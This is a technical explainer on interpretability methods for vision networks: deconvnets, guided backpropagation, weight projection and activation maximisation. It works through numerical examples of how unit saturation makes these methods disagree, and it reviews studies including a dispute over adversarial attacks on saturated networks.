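For each channel it examines, "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" shows projections back to the pixels from the nine photographs in a test set that activated the channel most. The photographs for one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common, but all nine projections showed the grass in the background. The paper also checks the projections by covering different parts of a photograph with a grey square. A channel's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in its projection. This supports the location of the projected pattern, but not its exact shape or colours.

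The same experiment showed that what a unit responds to can differ from what most affects the network's decision. In a photograph of a car, the most active fifth-layer channel responded to lettering on the bodywork, while the network's output for the correct class depended most on the wheel.

Zeiler and Fergus also used such pictures to improve an existing network. When they drew its first two layers, they found filters for very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between, along with artefacts from moving the filters four pixels at a time. They made the first-layer filters smaller and moved them two pixels at a time, and the network classified images more accurately.

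A deconvnet is close to an ordinary gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) showed in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that the two differ mainly in how they handle a ReLU. Suppose three ReLU units have pre-activations of 2, −1 and 3 for the photograph, and the values passed back to them are −1, 4 and 2. The gradient blocks the second value, because that unit was inactive, and passes on (−1, 0, 2). The deconvnet blocks the first value, because it is negative, and passes on (0, 4, 2), even though the second unit was inactive. Guided backpropagation, a later method, applies both rules and passes on (0, 0, 2).

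Discarding negative values makes the pictures cleaner but loses information about what lowers the unit's activation. The switches come from one photograph, so the projection resembles a piece of that photograph, as Zeiler and Fergus note. Pullbacks keep the gains from one input, so they also depend on the choice of input. It is therefore unclear how much of such a picture comes from the unit.

### Pictures that hardly depend on the unit

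Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient Deconvolutional Networks*, tested whether backward projections are useful for visualising single neurons and called their answer "partially negative". They found that a projection depended mainly on what the network had recorded while processing the photograph, such as the switches, and much less on the neuron it started from. A sharp picture of a dog may therefore show only that the photograph contained a dog.

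This can happen even in an untrained network. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) considers a network with one hidden layer of many ReLU units and random weights. A photograph activates the units whose weighted sum is positive, which means that their weight vectors point roughly towards it. Guided backpropagation adds up the weight vectors of these active units, using only positive multipliers. The parts of these vectors at right angles to the photograph cancel on average, so the sum points in the photograph's direction. An ordinary gradient uses both positive and negative multipliers, so the parts that point towards the photograph cancel as well.

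Zheng and colleagues use this to explain an earlier result by Adebayo and colleagues, who replaced a trained network's weights with random ones. The network's decisions changed drastically, yet several backward methods often produced nearly the same pictures as before. Zheng and colleagues still consider these pictures useful as a record of the input information the network uses, but such a record does not show a unit's preferred input.

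Other backward methods fail for a different reason, which Sixt and colleagues analysed in *When Explanations Lie* (2019). Several methods for explaining a network's decisions use only the positive weights when they pass a signal backward, so each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries. The product of many such matrices usually approaches rank one, meaning that all its columns point in the same direction. The method therefore produces nearly the same picture whatever signal enters at the top.

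Suppose two units' signals start as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every layer multiplies them by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Only the signals' directions need comparing, because their overall size doesn't matter.

| Layers passed | From the first unit | From the second unit | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 36.9° |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 12.7° |
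| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 4.2° |

The possible directions initially span a right angle. Each layer narrows this range, and after three layers the two pictures are almost indistinguishable. Negative entries in the matrix can prevent this. For example, a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) turns both signals by 45°, so they stay at right angles through any number of such layers.

Sixt and colleagues also measured the effect in trained networks by sending back different random signals and comparing the directions in which they arrived. Every method they tested except DeepLIFT gave pictures that were largely independent of the later layers' weights. The deconvnet was one of these methods, even though the argument about non-negative matrices doesn't apply to it, because its filtering step keeps negative weights. Zheng and colleagues point out that the argument doesn't cover guided backpropagation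 either.

Lee's sums and expanded weights keep the signs of all the weights and don't use a photograph, so neither argument applies to them. A simple check for any method that does use a photograph is to project back from several units on the same photograph. If the pictures look alike, they contain little information about the units.

### A filter is not the pattern it detects

Another problem is that people tend to read a picture of a unit's weights as a picture of what the unit detects. The two can differ even for a single linear unit, where there are no layers to multiply and the weights describe the unit's computation exactly.

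Suppose every two-pixel image in a dataset is the sum of a signal along (1, 0), which brightens only the left pixel, and a distractor along (1, 1), which brightens both pixels equally. With signal strength s and distractor strength d, the image is (s + d, d). To output s, a unit needs the weights (1, −1), because (s + d) − d = s. For example, if s = 2 and d = 5, the image is (7, 5) and the unit outputs 2.

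The gradient is also (1, −1), and among images of length 1 the preferred input is (0.71, −0.71). Activation maximisation and weight projection therefore produce the same picture, a bright pixel beside a dark one. But the signal doesn't darken the right pixel, and the weight of −1 is there only to subtract the distractor. Neither picture shows the signal, so agreement between the two methods doesn't confirm that they show it.

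Both pictures are still correct about the unit's function. The image (0.71, −0.71) gives a pre-activation of 1.41, compared with 1 for the pure signal (1, 0). But the pictures don't show that the unit has learned to find dark right pixels in its dataset, which contains none if the distractor can only brighten the image.

Haufe and colleagues drew this distinction in 2014 for linear models of brain recordings, where scientists had read large weights as evidence that a brain region was involved in a task. In 2017, Kindermans and colleagues applied it to neural networks with a method called PatternNet. It estimates the pattern from the data as well as the weights. For a linear unit with weights w, the pattern is

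a = Σw / (w′Σw),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how much each pixel varies and how the pixels vary together. If the signal has variance 1 and the distractor has variance 4, and the two are independent, Σ has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 4). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), which is the signal.

This calculation relies on the signal and distractor being independent. If they tend to occur together, with a covariance of 0.5, the same formula gives the direction (1.5, 0.5), and the picture includes part of the distractor. The correction also doesn't carry over easily to deep networks, since PatternAttribution, a companion method that combines the patterns with the weights at every layer, is one of the methods that failed the tests by Sixt and colleagues.

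### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The best evidence that people can draw a unit correctly from its weights comes from a family of units in a middle layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) studied them for *Circuits*, a series of articles on how small groups of units work together. Each unit responds to curved edges and lines facing in a particular direction, and together the units cover every direction.

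Activation maximisation draws a curve for each of these units, and the photographs that activate them most contain curves in the same direction. Both kinds of evidence concern only the highest activations, so the researchers also drew artificial curves and rotated them. As a curve turned away from one unit's preferred direction, that unit's activation fell and the next unit's rose.

The weights show how the network detects curves. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues describe in *Zoom In* (2020) how curve detectors take input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. The positive weights from a simpler detector with a similar direction lie along a curve, so the later unit responds to short pieces that line up into a longer arc. The weights from detectors of the opposite direction are negative. For a curve detector facing another way, the arrangement of weights is rotated to match.

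In 2021, Cammarata and colleagues used this account to set the weights of a small network by hand, without any training. The resulting units responded to curves much as the original curve detectors do. This is a stricter test than reading the weights, because a network built from an account that lacks an essential part will not work, while the same gap could go unnoticed in a plausible explanation of existing weights.

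The agreement is persuasive because the methods have different weaknesses. A smoothness penalty could turn noise into a curve in a synthesised picture, but it wouldn't affect the photographs or the weights. Some doubt remains because *Zoom In* leaves many of the smaller weights unexplained, and its evidence doesn't rule out that some other, rare kind of image also activates the units.

Curve detectors are also an easy case. They are only a few layers from the pixels, the simpler units below them are understandable, and anyone can draw a test curve. A deep unit that responds to something like dog fur has none of these advantages, so we can't infer from the success with curves how often the same approach would work for such units.

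### Bilinear layers

Another option is to build networks whose weights are easier to interpret, as Pearce and colleagues did in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024). Each unit in a bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them, giving (a·x)(b·x), with no activation function. The layer is still nonlinear, because doubling the inputs quadruples the output, but the weights alone describe this nonlinearity.

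A unit above such a layer adds up these products with its own weights. The result is x′Qx, where Q is a symmetric matrix calculated from the weights. The preferred input is exactly the eigenvector of Q with the largest eigenvalue (the direction that Q stretches the most without turning it), rescaled to the permitted length. The opposite image works equally well, since changing the sign of x doesn't change x′Qx.

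For example, if a unit multiplies the left pixel by the right one, Q has the rows (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). Its eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71), with eigenvalue 0.5, and (0.71, −0.71), with eigenvalue −0.5. The unit therefore responds most when both pixels are bright or both are dark, and least when one is bright and the other dark. The cancellation that hid the boundary detectors' inputs need not occur here either. A bilinear unit that responds to any departure from grey in the left pixel computes x₁ times x₁. Its leading eigenvector is (1, 0), or equally (−1, 0), which shows the left pixel, whereas Lee's sum for the corresponding pair of ReLU units was blank.

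Pearce and colleagues trained bilinear networks on small images, including handwritten digits. A few eigenvectors accounted for most of the output for each digit, and the leading ones looked like strokes.

These results don't apply to an ordinary network, because the designer has to choose bilinear layers before training. The exact solution also holds for only one such layer. With two, the output involves products of four pixel values, and no single set of eigenvectors gives the maximum. Bilinear layers also don't remove the difference between a filter and a pattern. If a bilinear unit squares x₁ − x₂, the sum that cancels the distractor, its leading eigenvector is (0.71, −0.71). This is again a bright pixel beside a dark one, although the signal is still (1, 0).

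## Why do the two methods disagree when units saturate?

Weight projection ignores the activation functions between a unit and the pixels. Gradient ascent accounts for them only through their slopes at the current image. When some of those slopes are close to zero, the two methods can produce quite different visualisations of the same unit, and either can be wrong. If there is a single sigmoid layer between the unit and the pixels, a short formula shows where the methods differ.

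### The gradient is a weight projection with gains

Suppose a unit takes input from n sigmoid units, which read the pixels directly. Lower unit j has the filter wⱼ, and the upper unit multiplies its activation by vⱼ. The upper unit's pre-activation is then

h(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x) + v₂σ(w₂·x) + … + vₙσ(wₙ·x),

where σ is the sigmoid. Erhan and colleagues write this as h = v′sigmoid(Wx), leaving out the biases.

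A small change to the image changes lower unit j's pre-activation by the product of that change with wⱼ. The sigmoid multiplies the result by its slope, sⱼ(1 − sⱼ), where sⱼ is the lower unit's activation, and the upper unit multiplies it by vⱼ. Adding up the contributions of all the lower units gives the gradient:

∂h/∂x = v₁s₁(1 − s₁)w₁ + … + vₙsₙ(1 − sₙ)wₙ = v′ diag(s(1 − s)) W.

Here diag(s(1 − s)) is a matrix with the slopes on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The slopes act as gains that change with the image, while the weights stay fixed. Weight projection computes v′W, which is the same sum with every gain set to 1.

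Without biases, a uniformly grey image (all pixels at 0) gives every lower unit a pre-activation of 0 and a gain of 0.25, so the gradient there is exactly a quarter of v′W. Weight projection therefore shows the change that would increase the unit's activation fastest, starting from grey. This change need not point towards the image that activates the unit most.

When the lower units don't saturate, how closely the gradient follows v′W depends on how much their gains differ. If all the pre-activations lie between −1 and 1, the gains lie between 0.197 and 0.25, and for orthogonal filters the two directions differ by at most 7°. If one pre-activation is 0 and another is 5, the difference can reach 71°.

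When the filters of lower units nearly cancel, a small difference in their gains can turn the gradient far from the projection. Suppose two lower units have filters (1, 0) and (−1, 0.1), each with weight 1, so their projection is (0, 0.1). With gains of 0.25 and 0.20, neither unit is close to saturation, yet the gradient is (0.05, 0.02), which is 68° from the projection. The projection can even point in a direction that lowers the unit's activation. With filters (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and weights 2 and 1, the projection is (1, 0), but if the gains are 0.05 and 0.25, the gradient is (−0.15, 0).

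### A steep path with little left to give

A two-pixel example shows how this affects the finished pictures. Let

h = σ(10x₁) + 2σ(x₂),

with the image's norm fixed at 3. One lower unit reads only x₁, through a weight of 10, and the other reads only x₂, through a weight of 1. The projection is v′W = (1 × 10, 2 × 1) = (10, 2), or (2.94, 0.59) when rescaled to length 3. It shows a bright pixel for x₁ and very little for x₂. At this image, h is 1.00 + 1.29 = 2.29.

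The true maximum is at (0.62, 2.94), where h = 1.00 + 1.90 = 2.90. The best image is therefore mostly x₂ and lies 67° from the projection.

The projection goes wrong because it measures how steeply each path rises but not how far it can rise. At the grey image, the x₁ unit already outputs 0.5, and its maximum is 1, so brightening x₁ can add at most 0.5 to h. Nearly all of that increase comes by x₁ = 0.6. Brightening x₂ can add up to 1, but slowly, so the image needs most of its permitted norm in x₂. Gradient ascent handles this case well. As x₁ grows, the slope of its unit falls sharply, and the search moves the norm to x₂.

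### A closed path

Adding a pixel x₃ and another lower unit reverses the result:

h = σ(10x₁) + 2σ(x₂) + 5σ(20x₃ − 30).

The x₃ unit has a strong negative bias. It outputs almost nothing until x₃ approaches 1.5, and then it quickly adds 5 to h.

If gradient ascent starts at (2, 2, 1), which has norm 3, the x₃ unit's pre-activation is 20 − 30 = −10, so its gain is 0.000045. Multiplying this by the path's weights, 5 × 20 = 100, gives a gradient for x₃ of only 0.0045, compared with 0.21 for x₂. The gradient for x₁ is about 0.00000002, because that unit is saturated near its maximum output.

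With a step size of 0.5, the first step leads to (2, 2.10, 1.002), and rescaling to norm 3 gives (1.95, 2.06, 0.98). x₃ falls even though its gradient was positive, because rescaling removes more than the step added. The next steps shrink x₃ further, which closes the path even more. The search ends at (0.62, 2.94, 0.00) with h = 2.90. This is the same picture as in the two-pixel example and shows no sign of the path that could have added 5.

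Weight projection gives (10, 2, 100), or (0.30, 0.06, 2.98) after rescaling. It points almost wholly at x₃ and reaches 6.98.

| Image | (x₁, x₂, x₃) | h |
|---|---|---|
| Starting image | (2, 2, 1) | 2.76 |
| Result of gradient ascent | (0.62, 2.94, 0.00) | 2.90 |
| Weight projection | (0.30, 0.06, 2.98) | 6.98 |
| True maximum | (0.55, 2.31, 1.83) | 7.81 |

Neither method finds the true maximum. The projection puts nearly the whole norm on x₃, although the x₃ unit is nearly saturated at 1.83, and so leaves out what x₂ could add. Weight projection gives too much weight to paths that are already saturated, while gradient ascent misses paths that are closed at the images it passes through. Someone who saw only the ascent picture would label this unit an x₂ detector, and the projection alone would lead them to call it an x₃ detector, which is closer but still omits an important pixel.

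The same thing can happen with inhibition. If a lower unit with a large negative weight is saturated near 1, switching it off would raise h a lot, but the gradient barely reflects this.

### One projection for very different networks

Multiplying all the first-layer weights by a factor k changes how much the lower units saturate without changing the projection's picture. The projection becomes v′(kW) = k(v′W), which is the same image after rescaling. The lower units go from almost linear at small k to something like on-off switches at large k. In the two-pixel example, h = σ(10kx₁) + 2σ(kx₂), and the rescaled projection stays at (2.94, 0.59).

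| k | Best image | h at best image | h at projection | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (2.94, 0.60) | 1.576 | 1.576 | 0.2° |
| 0.1 | (2.47, 1.70) | 2.007 | 1.979 | 23° |
| 1 | (0.62, 2.94) | 2.897 | 2.286 | 67° |
| 10 | (0.34, 2.98) | 3.000 | 2.994 | 72° |

At k = 0.01, weight projection is practically exact. At k = 1, it points in the wrong direction and loses a fifth of the possible value. At k = 10, the angular error is slightly larger, but almost no value is lost because both lower units are saturated over a wide range of images. Any image with x₁ above 0.1 and x₂ above 1 gives a value within 0.0002 of the upper limit of 3.

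A saturating unit hardly has a single preferred input. Gradient ascent would stop almost anywhere on the flat top of the unit's response, and the picture it produces would depend mainly on the starting image. So a large difference between two pictures doesn't by itself mean that one of them is a bad maximum, and it helps to check the unit's response to each picture before drawing that conclusion.

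### Plateaus from the unit's own activation function

So far, the objective has been the upper unit's pre-activation. Some searches maximise its activation instead, which multiplies the whole gradient by the slope of that unit's activation function. This doesn't move the maximum, but it can stop the search from reaching it.

If the starting image gives a sigmoid unit a pre-activation of −10, the sigmoid's slope is about 5,500 times smaller than at 0. A search that stops when the activation barely rises may therefore stop at once, leaving a picture that is little more than the starting noise.

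The activation also has a plateau at the top. Suppose the two-pixel edge detector from the first section has weights four times as large, (12, −16). Its preferred input of length 1 is still (0.6, −0.8), with a pre-activation of 20. The image (0.99, 0.12), a bright pixel beside a nearly grey one, has a pre-activation of only 10, but its activation is already 0.99995. A search that stops once the activation is within 0.0001 of its limit will accept this image, even though it is 60° from the best one and doesn't show the edge. Maximising the pre-activation avoids both plateaus because its gradient is (12, −16) everywhere.

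A classifier's softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities, creates similar plateaus, but using the pre-softmax scores doesn't always remove them. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) scaled the pixel intensities of photographs from zero up to their normal values and tracked the output of an Inception network. The pre-softmax score of the top class levelled off too, so the flattening must have come from earlier in the network.

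### When the gradient rounds to zero

A sigmoid's slope is never zero in exact arithmetic, but it can be zero when a computer calculates it. Computers store most network values as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant digits. To compute the activation s = 1/(1 + e^−z), the computer adds e^−z to 1. Once z exceeds about 16.6, e^−z is too small to change the stored sum, so the computed activation is exactly 1 and the computed slope, s(1 − s), is exactly 0.

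The sigmoid's computed slope reaches zero much further out at the bottom of the curve than at the top. Floating-point numbers can be much closer to 0 than to 1, so a 32-bit sigmoid keeps a non-zero slope down to a pre-activation of about −88. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so rounding affects both ends, and its computed slope is zero beyond about ±9. In 16-bit half precision, the sigmoid's slope is already zero above about 7.6.

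At the starting image (2, 2, 1), the x₁ unit has a pre-activation of 20. Its true slope is 0.000000002, but a 32-bit program will return 0. This does no harm here because the unit's output is already almost at its maximum. In a deep network, a zero slope also blocks any gradient that would have passed through the unit to the layers below.

Many programs rescale each gradient to a fixed length before taking a step. This helps when the whole gradient is small, but not when it is zero. It also doesn't correct the gradient's direction, because it multiplies the contributions of open and closed paths by the same number.

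### Networks trained to saturate

In 2017, two research groups disagreed about what happened when networks with extreme saturation were attacked with adversarial examples. The most common attacks follow the gradient from the network's output back to the pixels, as activation maximisation does, so they run into the same flat regions.

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, took their idea from the branches of biological neurons, which often behave like switches. They trained networks on handwritten digits with a penalty on units that weren't saturated. For sigmoid units, the penalty was proportional to the sum of the slopes s(1 − s), so training reduced the gains that appear in the gradient formula above. Training worked well only when they increased the penalty gradually, from 0 to 1.74 in steps of 0.001.

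The saturated sigmoid network classified 97.01% of normal test images correctly, almost as many as an ordinary network (97.6%). The attack changed every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that increased the network's error. It reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0% but the saturated network's only to 94.43%.

Nayebi and Ganguli also moved in a straight line from an image of one digit to an image of another. The ordinary network's output changed smoothly, while the saturated network's output stayed almost constant over long stretches and then jumped. Next, they tried to turn images into a chosen other digit in small gradient steps. This usually took fewer than 10 steps with the ordinary network. With the saturated network, it failed in several cases, such as turning a 3 into a 7, and the longest search ran for 30 million steps.

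Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, suspected that the attacks were failing for numerical reasons, so they trained similar networks and examined the gradients. In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98.2% of the gradient's elements were exactly zero. The rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in the ordinary network, so they could easily have been rounding errors. For 97.9% of the images, every element was zero, so the attack left them unchanged. On the remaining images, it succeeded 62% of the time.

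To fix this, they made the sigmoids less steep while computing the gradient. A deeply saturated unit still outputs nearly 0 or 1 after this change, but its slope becomes large enough to compute. They then gave the altered images to the original network, with its steep sigmoids. For the ReLU network, whose softmax had saturated, they instead scaled down the activations of the output layer. The table shows each network's accuracy.

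| Network | Normal images | Ordinary attack | Attack with stabler gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary | 98% | 2.5% | – |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, ordinary | 98.7% | 0.2% | – |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

The saturated networks were about as easy to fool as the ordinary ones once the gradient could be computed. Brendel and Bethge didn't have the original code, so they couldn't be sure the same attack would work on Nayebi and Ganguli's own networks. They call the reduction in steepness modest, although the attack worked well only when the steepness was less than a thousandth of its original value. Zero gradients alone don't explain the 30-million-step search, because the image kept changing. The search may have been following rounding errors, but nobody has shown this.

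Neither group visualised units, but their exchange shows that a failed gradient search is poor evidence about what a network responds to. If activation maximisation returns noise or cannot raise a unit's activation, the computed gradient may have been useless. The saturated networks also had more extreme weights than the ordinary ones, with most near zero and a few very large. Those few would have the most influence on a picture made by weight projection, and large weights also drive units into saturation.

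### Has anyone measured the disagreement?

In the comparison described in the previous section, Erhan and colleagues also tested a third method, which works only for deep belief nets. These nets can generate images, so the researchers held one unit's activation at 1 and averaged the images the net produced. On handwritten digits, these averages nearly always looked like digits. Activation maximisation produced images that looked more like parts of digits. These may show more accurately what the single unit responds to, since other units also influence the generated images.

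This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of saturation. The researchers kept only 100 filters per unit, so a projection could have missed part of a pattern because the relevant filter was not among them. They also judged the pictures by eye and didn't report how many lower units were saturated. Their formula predicts that the methods will diverge under saturation, but the pictures don't test that prediction.

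Later warnings mostly repeat the theoretical point. For example, *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) warns that plots of hidden-layer weights may mislead because of the nonlinearities between layers, but it doesn't measure the effect.

Hao (2020) ran a cleaner test of saturation, from language processing, in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*. He set the weights of small LSTMs, which are networks with a memory that read a sequence one symbol at a time, by hand so that he knew how they worked. One network detected certain pairs of letters, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it, using counters that increased in steps of tanh(u). Raising u pushed the tanh further into saturation without changing the network's classifications.

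Hao then used gradients to estimate how much each letter of the input "accb" had contributed to the answer. One method, which multiplies each input by its gradient, still gave some letters a non-zero score at u = 4. At u = 8, where the slope of tanh is about 0.0000005, all the scores were zero, although the network still gave the right answer for the same reason. In another of his networks, which matched brackets, the saturation was so strong that all the gradient methods gave only zero scores.

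Hao's experiment shows that saturation alone can make a gradient vanish while the network's behaviour stays the same. But his methods are attribution methods, which explain a network's answer to a given input rather than search for a preferred input. He also didn't compare them with weight projection.

The closest later comparison on images is *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025), which replaces gradients with pullbacks. A pullback treats the network as a linear function whose gains depend on the current image, and projects back through the weights using those gains. Unlike a gradient, it leaves out how the gains would change if the image changed.

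For ReLU layers, a pullback and a gradient are identical, because a ReLU's gain is 0 or 1 and stays constant under small changes. Satkiewicz and colleagues therefore softened the ReLUs in the backward pass, with the aim of averaging over similar images. Suppose a unit's pre-activation is −0.5 for a photograph and varies around this value with a standard deviation of 1 for similar ones. The unit would be active for about 31% of them, so the softened version passes back 31% of the signal instead of none.

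The tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, two convolutional networks and a transformer. Each comparison replaced the gradients in a method with pullbacks and scored the result on one of five measures. The pullback version was better in 46 of 60 comparisons, worse in 7 and inconclusive in 7. One measure, infidelity, is how badly an explanation predicts the effect of changing the image. In a five-step search on ResNet50, pullbacks reduced it by a factor of 5.5. After ten steps towards the class "ostrich", pullbacks produced ostrich-like necks and beaks in photographs without ostriches, whereas gradients usually produced noise.

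These results suggest that closed units do keep useful information out of the gradient. They don't settle how weight projection and activation maximisation compare, because the pullbacks still depended on a photograph and the researchers didn't vary the amount of saturation. The researchers also studied only class outputs, leaving hidden units to future work. The sharper pictures were less specific to their class. On a test of how similar the explanations for different classes are (0 is best), the five-step pullback search scored 0.212 for ResNet50 and the gradient search scored 0.002. Satkiewicz and colleagues think the higher score may partly reflect features that the classes really share.

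No published experiment appears to have varied saturation in a trained image network while comparing activation maximisation with plain weight projection. An experiment could train a sigmoid network, multiply its first-layer weights and biases by different factors, as in the table for k above, and measure how strongly the unit responds to each method's picture. The projected picture would be the same for every factor, so any change in the comparison would come from the activation functions.

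### Better starting points

Maximising the pre-activation removes the plateaus caused by the unit's own activation function, but not those caused by closed units in the layers below. In the three-pixel example, h was already a pre-activation.

Starting the search from several images can help with closed units. Zeiler and Fergus criticised Erhan's method for needing a careful choice of starting image, and Zhu and Cangelosi also describe it as a search for a local maximum only. In the three-pixel example, a start with x₂ near 2 leads to the true maximum if x₃ is above about 1.13. This corresponds to a cosine of 0.38 between the starting image and the x₃ unit's filter. (The cosine of the angle between two images is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.)

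With only three pixels, random images often reach this value. For an image of 784 pixels, the size of a handwritten digit in Erhan's experiments, the cosine between random noise and a given filter is typically about 0.04. A cosine of 0.38 would be ten standard deviations from the mean, so thousands of random starts would probably all miss the path. Even if many searches from random noise agree, this is therefore weak evidence that no closed path exists.

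Photographs are better starting images because they contain the patterns that the lower units learned to detect. The projection is also a good starting image. Gradient ascent from the projection, (0.30, 0.06, 2.98), begins with the x₃ unit fully active, moves some of the norm to x₂ and reaches the true maximum of 7.81. This combines the strengths of the two methods, but it does not help when cancelling paths leave the projection blank, as they do for the boundary detectors in the previous section.

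Nguyen and colleagues mention searches that don't use gradients. These searches change the image, measure the unit's response and keep the changes that increase it, so a zero gradient doesn't in itself stop them. But on a plateau, small changes make no measurable difference to the response, and large random changes rarely help when the image has thousands of pixels.

### Softening and averaging

Brendel and Bethge's remedy also works on the three-pixel example. Dividing all the lower units' pre-activations by 10 changes their values at the starting image from 20, 2 and −10 to 2, 0.2 and −1. The gradient then points along (1.05, 0.50, 19.7), almost entirely towards x₃. A search on the softened unit ends near (0.95, 0.23, 2.84), where the original unit's h is 7.12. Continuing from there with the original sigmoids raises h to 7.81.

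Softening is a compromise between the two methods. Without it, the search follows the ordinary gradient. As the divisor grows, every gain approaches 0.25 and the gradient's direction approaches that of v′W, so a heavily softened search makes the same errors as weight projection, including blank pictures where paths cancel. The search should end with the original activation functions, because otherwise the picture shows the preferred input of a different network.

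Another remedy, borrowed from attribution, is to average the gradient over a series of images instead of using only the last. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of a function that rises by 0.993 as its input goes from 0 to 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at the end. Multiplying this final slope by the input suggests that the input hardly matters, whereas using the average slope over the path gives the correct 0.993. Hao found that such an average, called integrated gradients, still gave non-zero scores at u = 64.

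In the three-pixel example, the average along the line from grey to (2, 2, 1) credits x₁ with 0.50, x₂ with 0.76 and x₃ with 0.0002. It correctly recovers x₁'s contribution, which the gradient at (2, 2, 1) doesn't show. But x₃ still gets almost no credit, because its unit stays closed along the entire line. Averaging can therefore explain a response that has occurred, but it misses any pathway that stays closed in all the images along the line.

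The saturated part of the line can also distort the average. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* that, for ImageNet classifiers, gradients from regions where the output barely changes contributed disproportionately to the result. A version that relied mainly on the unsaturated regions was more faithful to the model and less sensitive to noise.

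### Checking for saturation

It makes sense to check for saturation before trusting either picture. One simple measure is the share of lower units whose slope is below a threshold, such as the 0.001 that Lillo and Cheney use. At (2, 2, 1), two of the three lower units are saturated by this definition. Since a few units may matter much more than the others, it helps to weight each unit by the size of its contribution to v′W. These sizes are 10, 2 and 100, and the saturated units account for 110 of the total 112, so the gradient there contains almost nothing of what the projection shows.

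Another measure is the cosine between the gradient and v′W. At (2, 2, 1), it is 0.04, which clearly indicates that the methods will disagree but not which of them is wrong. A high value at the starting image doesn't mean they will agree. In the two-pixel example, it is exactly 1 at the grey image, yet the best image lies 67° from the projection. The cosine at the end of the search is more informative. At a maximum with a fixed norm, the gradient points in the same direction as the image, so the cosine measures how similar the two finished pictures are. It is 0.39 in the two-pixel example and 0.04 after the failed search with three pixels.

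The most direct check is to feed both pictures to the network and compare the unit's pre-activations. Activation maximisation has a built-in advantage in this comparison. If the projection still gives the higher pre-activation, as it did in the three-pixel example (6.98 against 2.90), the search has missed a better image. If activation maximisation gives the higher one, the projection is not the preferred input, but the search may still have missed a closed path that the projection also fails to show.

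## Where do present-day vision models saturate?

Current image networks have parts whose output flattens over some range of inputs, though few still use sigmoids in their hidden layers like the examples in the previous section. How much this flattening harms a visualisation depends on where the flat range lies and whether the search has to cross it.

### Silent ReLU units

A ReLU unit saturates only for negative pre-activations, where its slope is exactly 0. It has no upper limit, so gradient ascent doesn't stall once the unit is active, but it can stall before then. Selective units are inactive most of the time. According to *Curve Detectors*, one curve detector in InceptionV1 is active in 11% of cases across the dataset, and its average pre-activation is about −200. If gradient ascent started from noise to maximise this unit's activation, the gradient would probably be zero and the image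 would never change.

Maximising the pre-activation solves this for the unit itself. The tutorial for Lucid, the software behind *Feature Visualization*, does so by choosing the layer's values before the ReLU. Lucid also has a substitute gradient for ReLUs, which the PyTorch package visual reimplements. Visual uses the substitute only in the first 16 steps, and only if the ordinary gradient through a ReLU layer is zero for the whole image. The substitute passes the signal back to silent units as if they were active, except where this would lower their pre-activations further.

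Suppose a layer has three silent units with pre-activations of −2, −1 and −3, and the signals arriving from above are 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, where a positive number means that a higher output would help. The ordinary gradient is (0, 0, 0) and the substitute is (0.5, 0, 0.1). If the first unit had a pre-activation of 2 instead, the ordinary gradient would be (0.5, 0, 0), which isn't zero, so the substitute wouldn't apply and the third unit would get no signal. The rule can therefore restart a stalled search, but it doesn't help a silent unit when an active unit in the same layer has a nonzero gradient. The layers below the chosen unit nearly always have some active units, so the rule will seldom help there.

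ReLU6, common in networks designed for phones, also cuts off values above 6, so it is flat at both ends. The package treats the upper end the same way, letting through only signals that would bring the value back down.

Weight projection counts the path through a silent unit as open, even if it is closed for almost all photographs.

### Searches that get stuck on rectifiers

Erhan's searches usually reached the same maximum, but his networks were small and used sigmoids. In *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024) suspect that searches on today's deeper ReLU networks often fail. They tested gradient ascent on simple functions whose best image is known to be completely white. Pixels range from −1 (black) to 1 (white).

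One function adds up the ReLU of every pixel. Any pixel that starts below 0 gets no gradient and stays dark. A leaky ReLU, which has a small slope on the negative side, lets these pixels brighten, but more slowly than the others. With a negative slope of 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, a pixel at 0.5 turns white in 5 steps, while a pixel at −0.5 needs 60. If the search stops early, the picture still shows much of the starting noise.

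Leaky ReLUs can also create false peaks. One of the test functions sums LReLU(x) + LReLU(−0.2x) over all pixels, again with a negative slope of 0.1. A white pixel contributes 0.98, a grey one 0 and a black one 0.1. A pixel that starts slightly darker than grey therefore turns black and stays black. Weight projection would get this case right, because the weights 1 and −0.2 have a positive sum.

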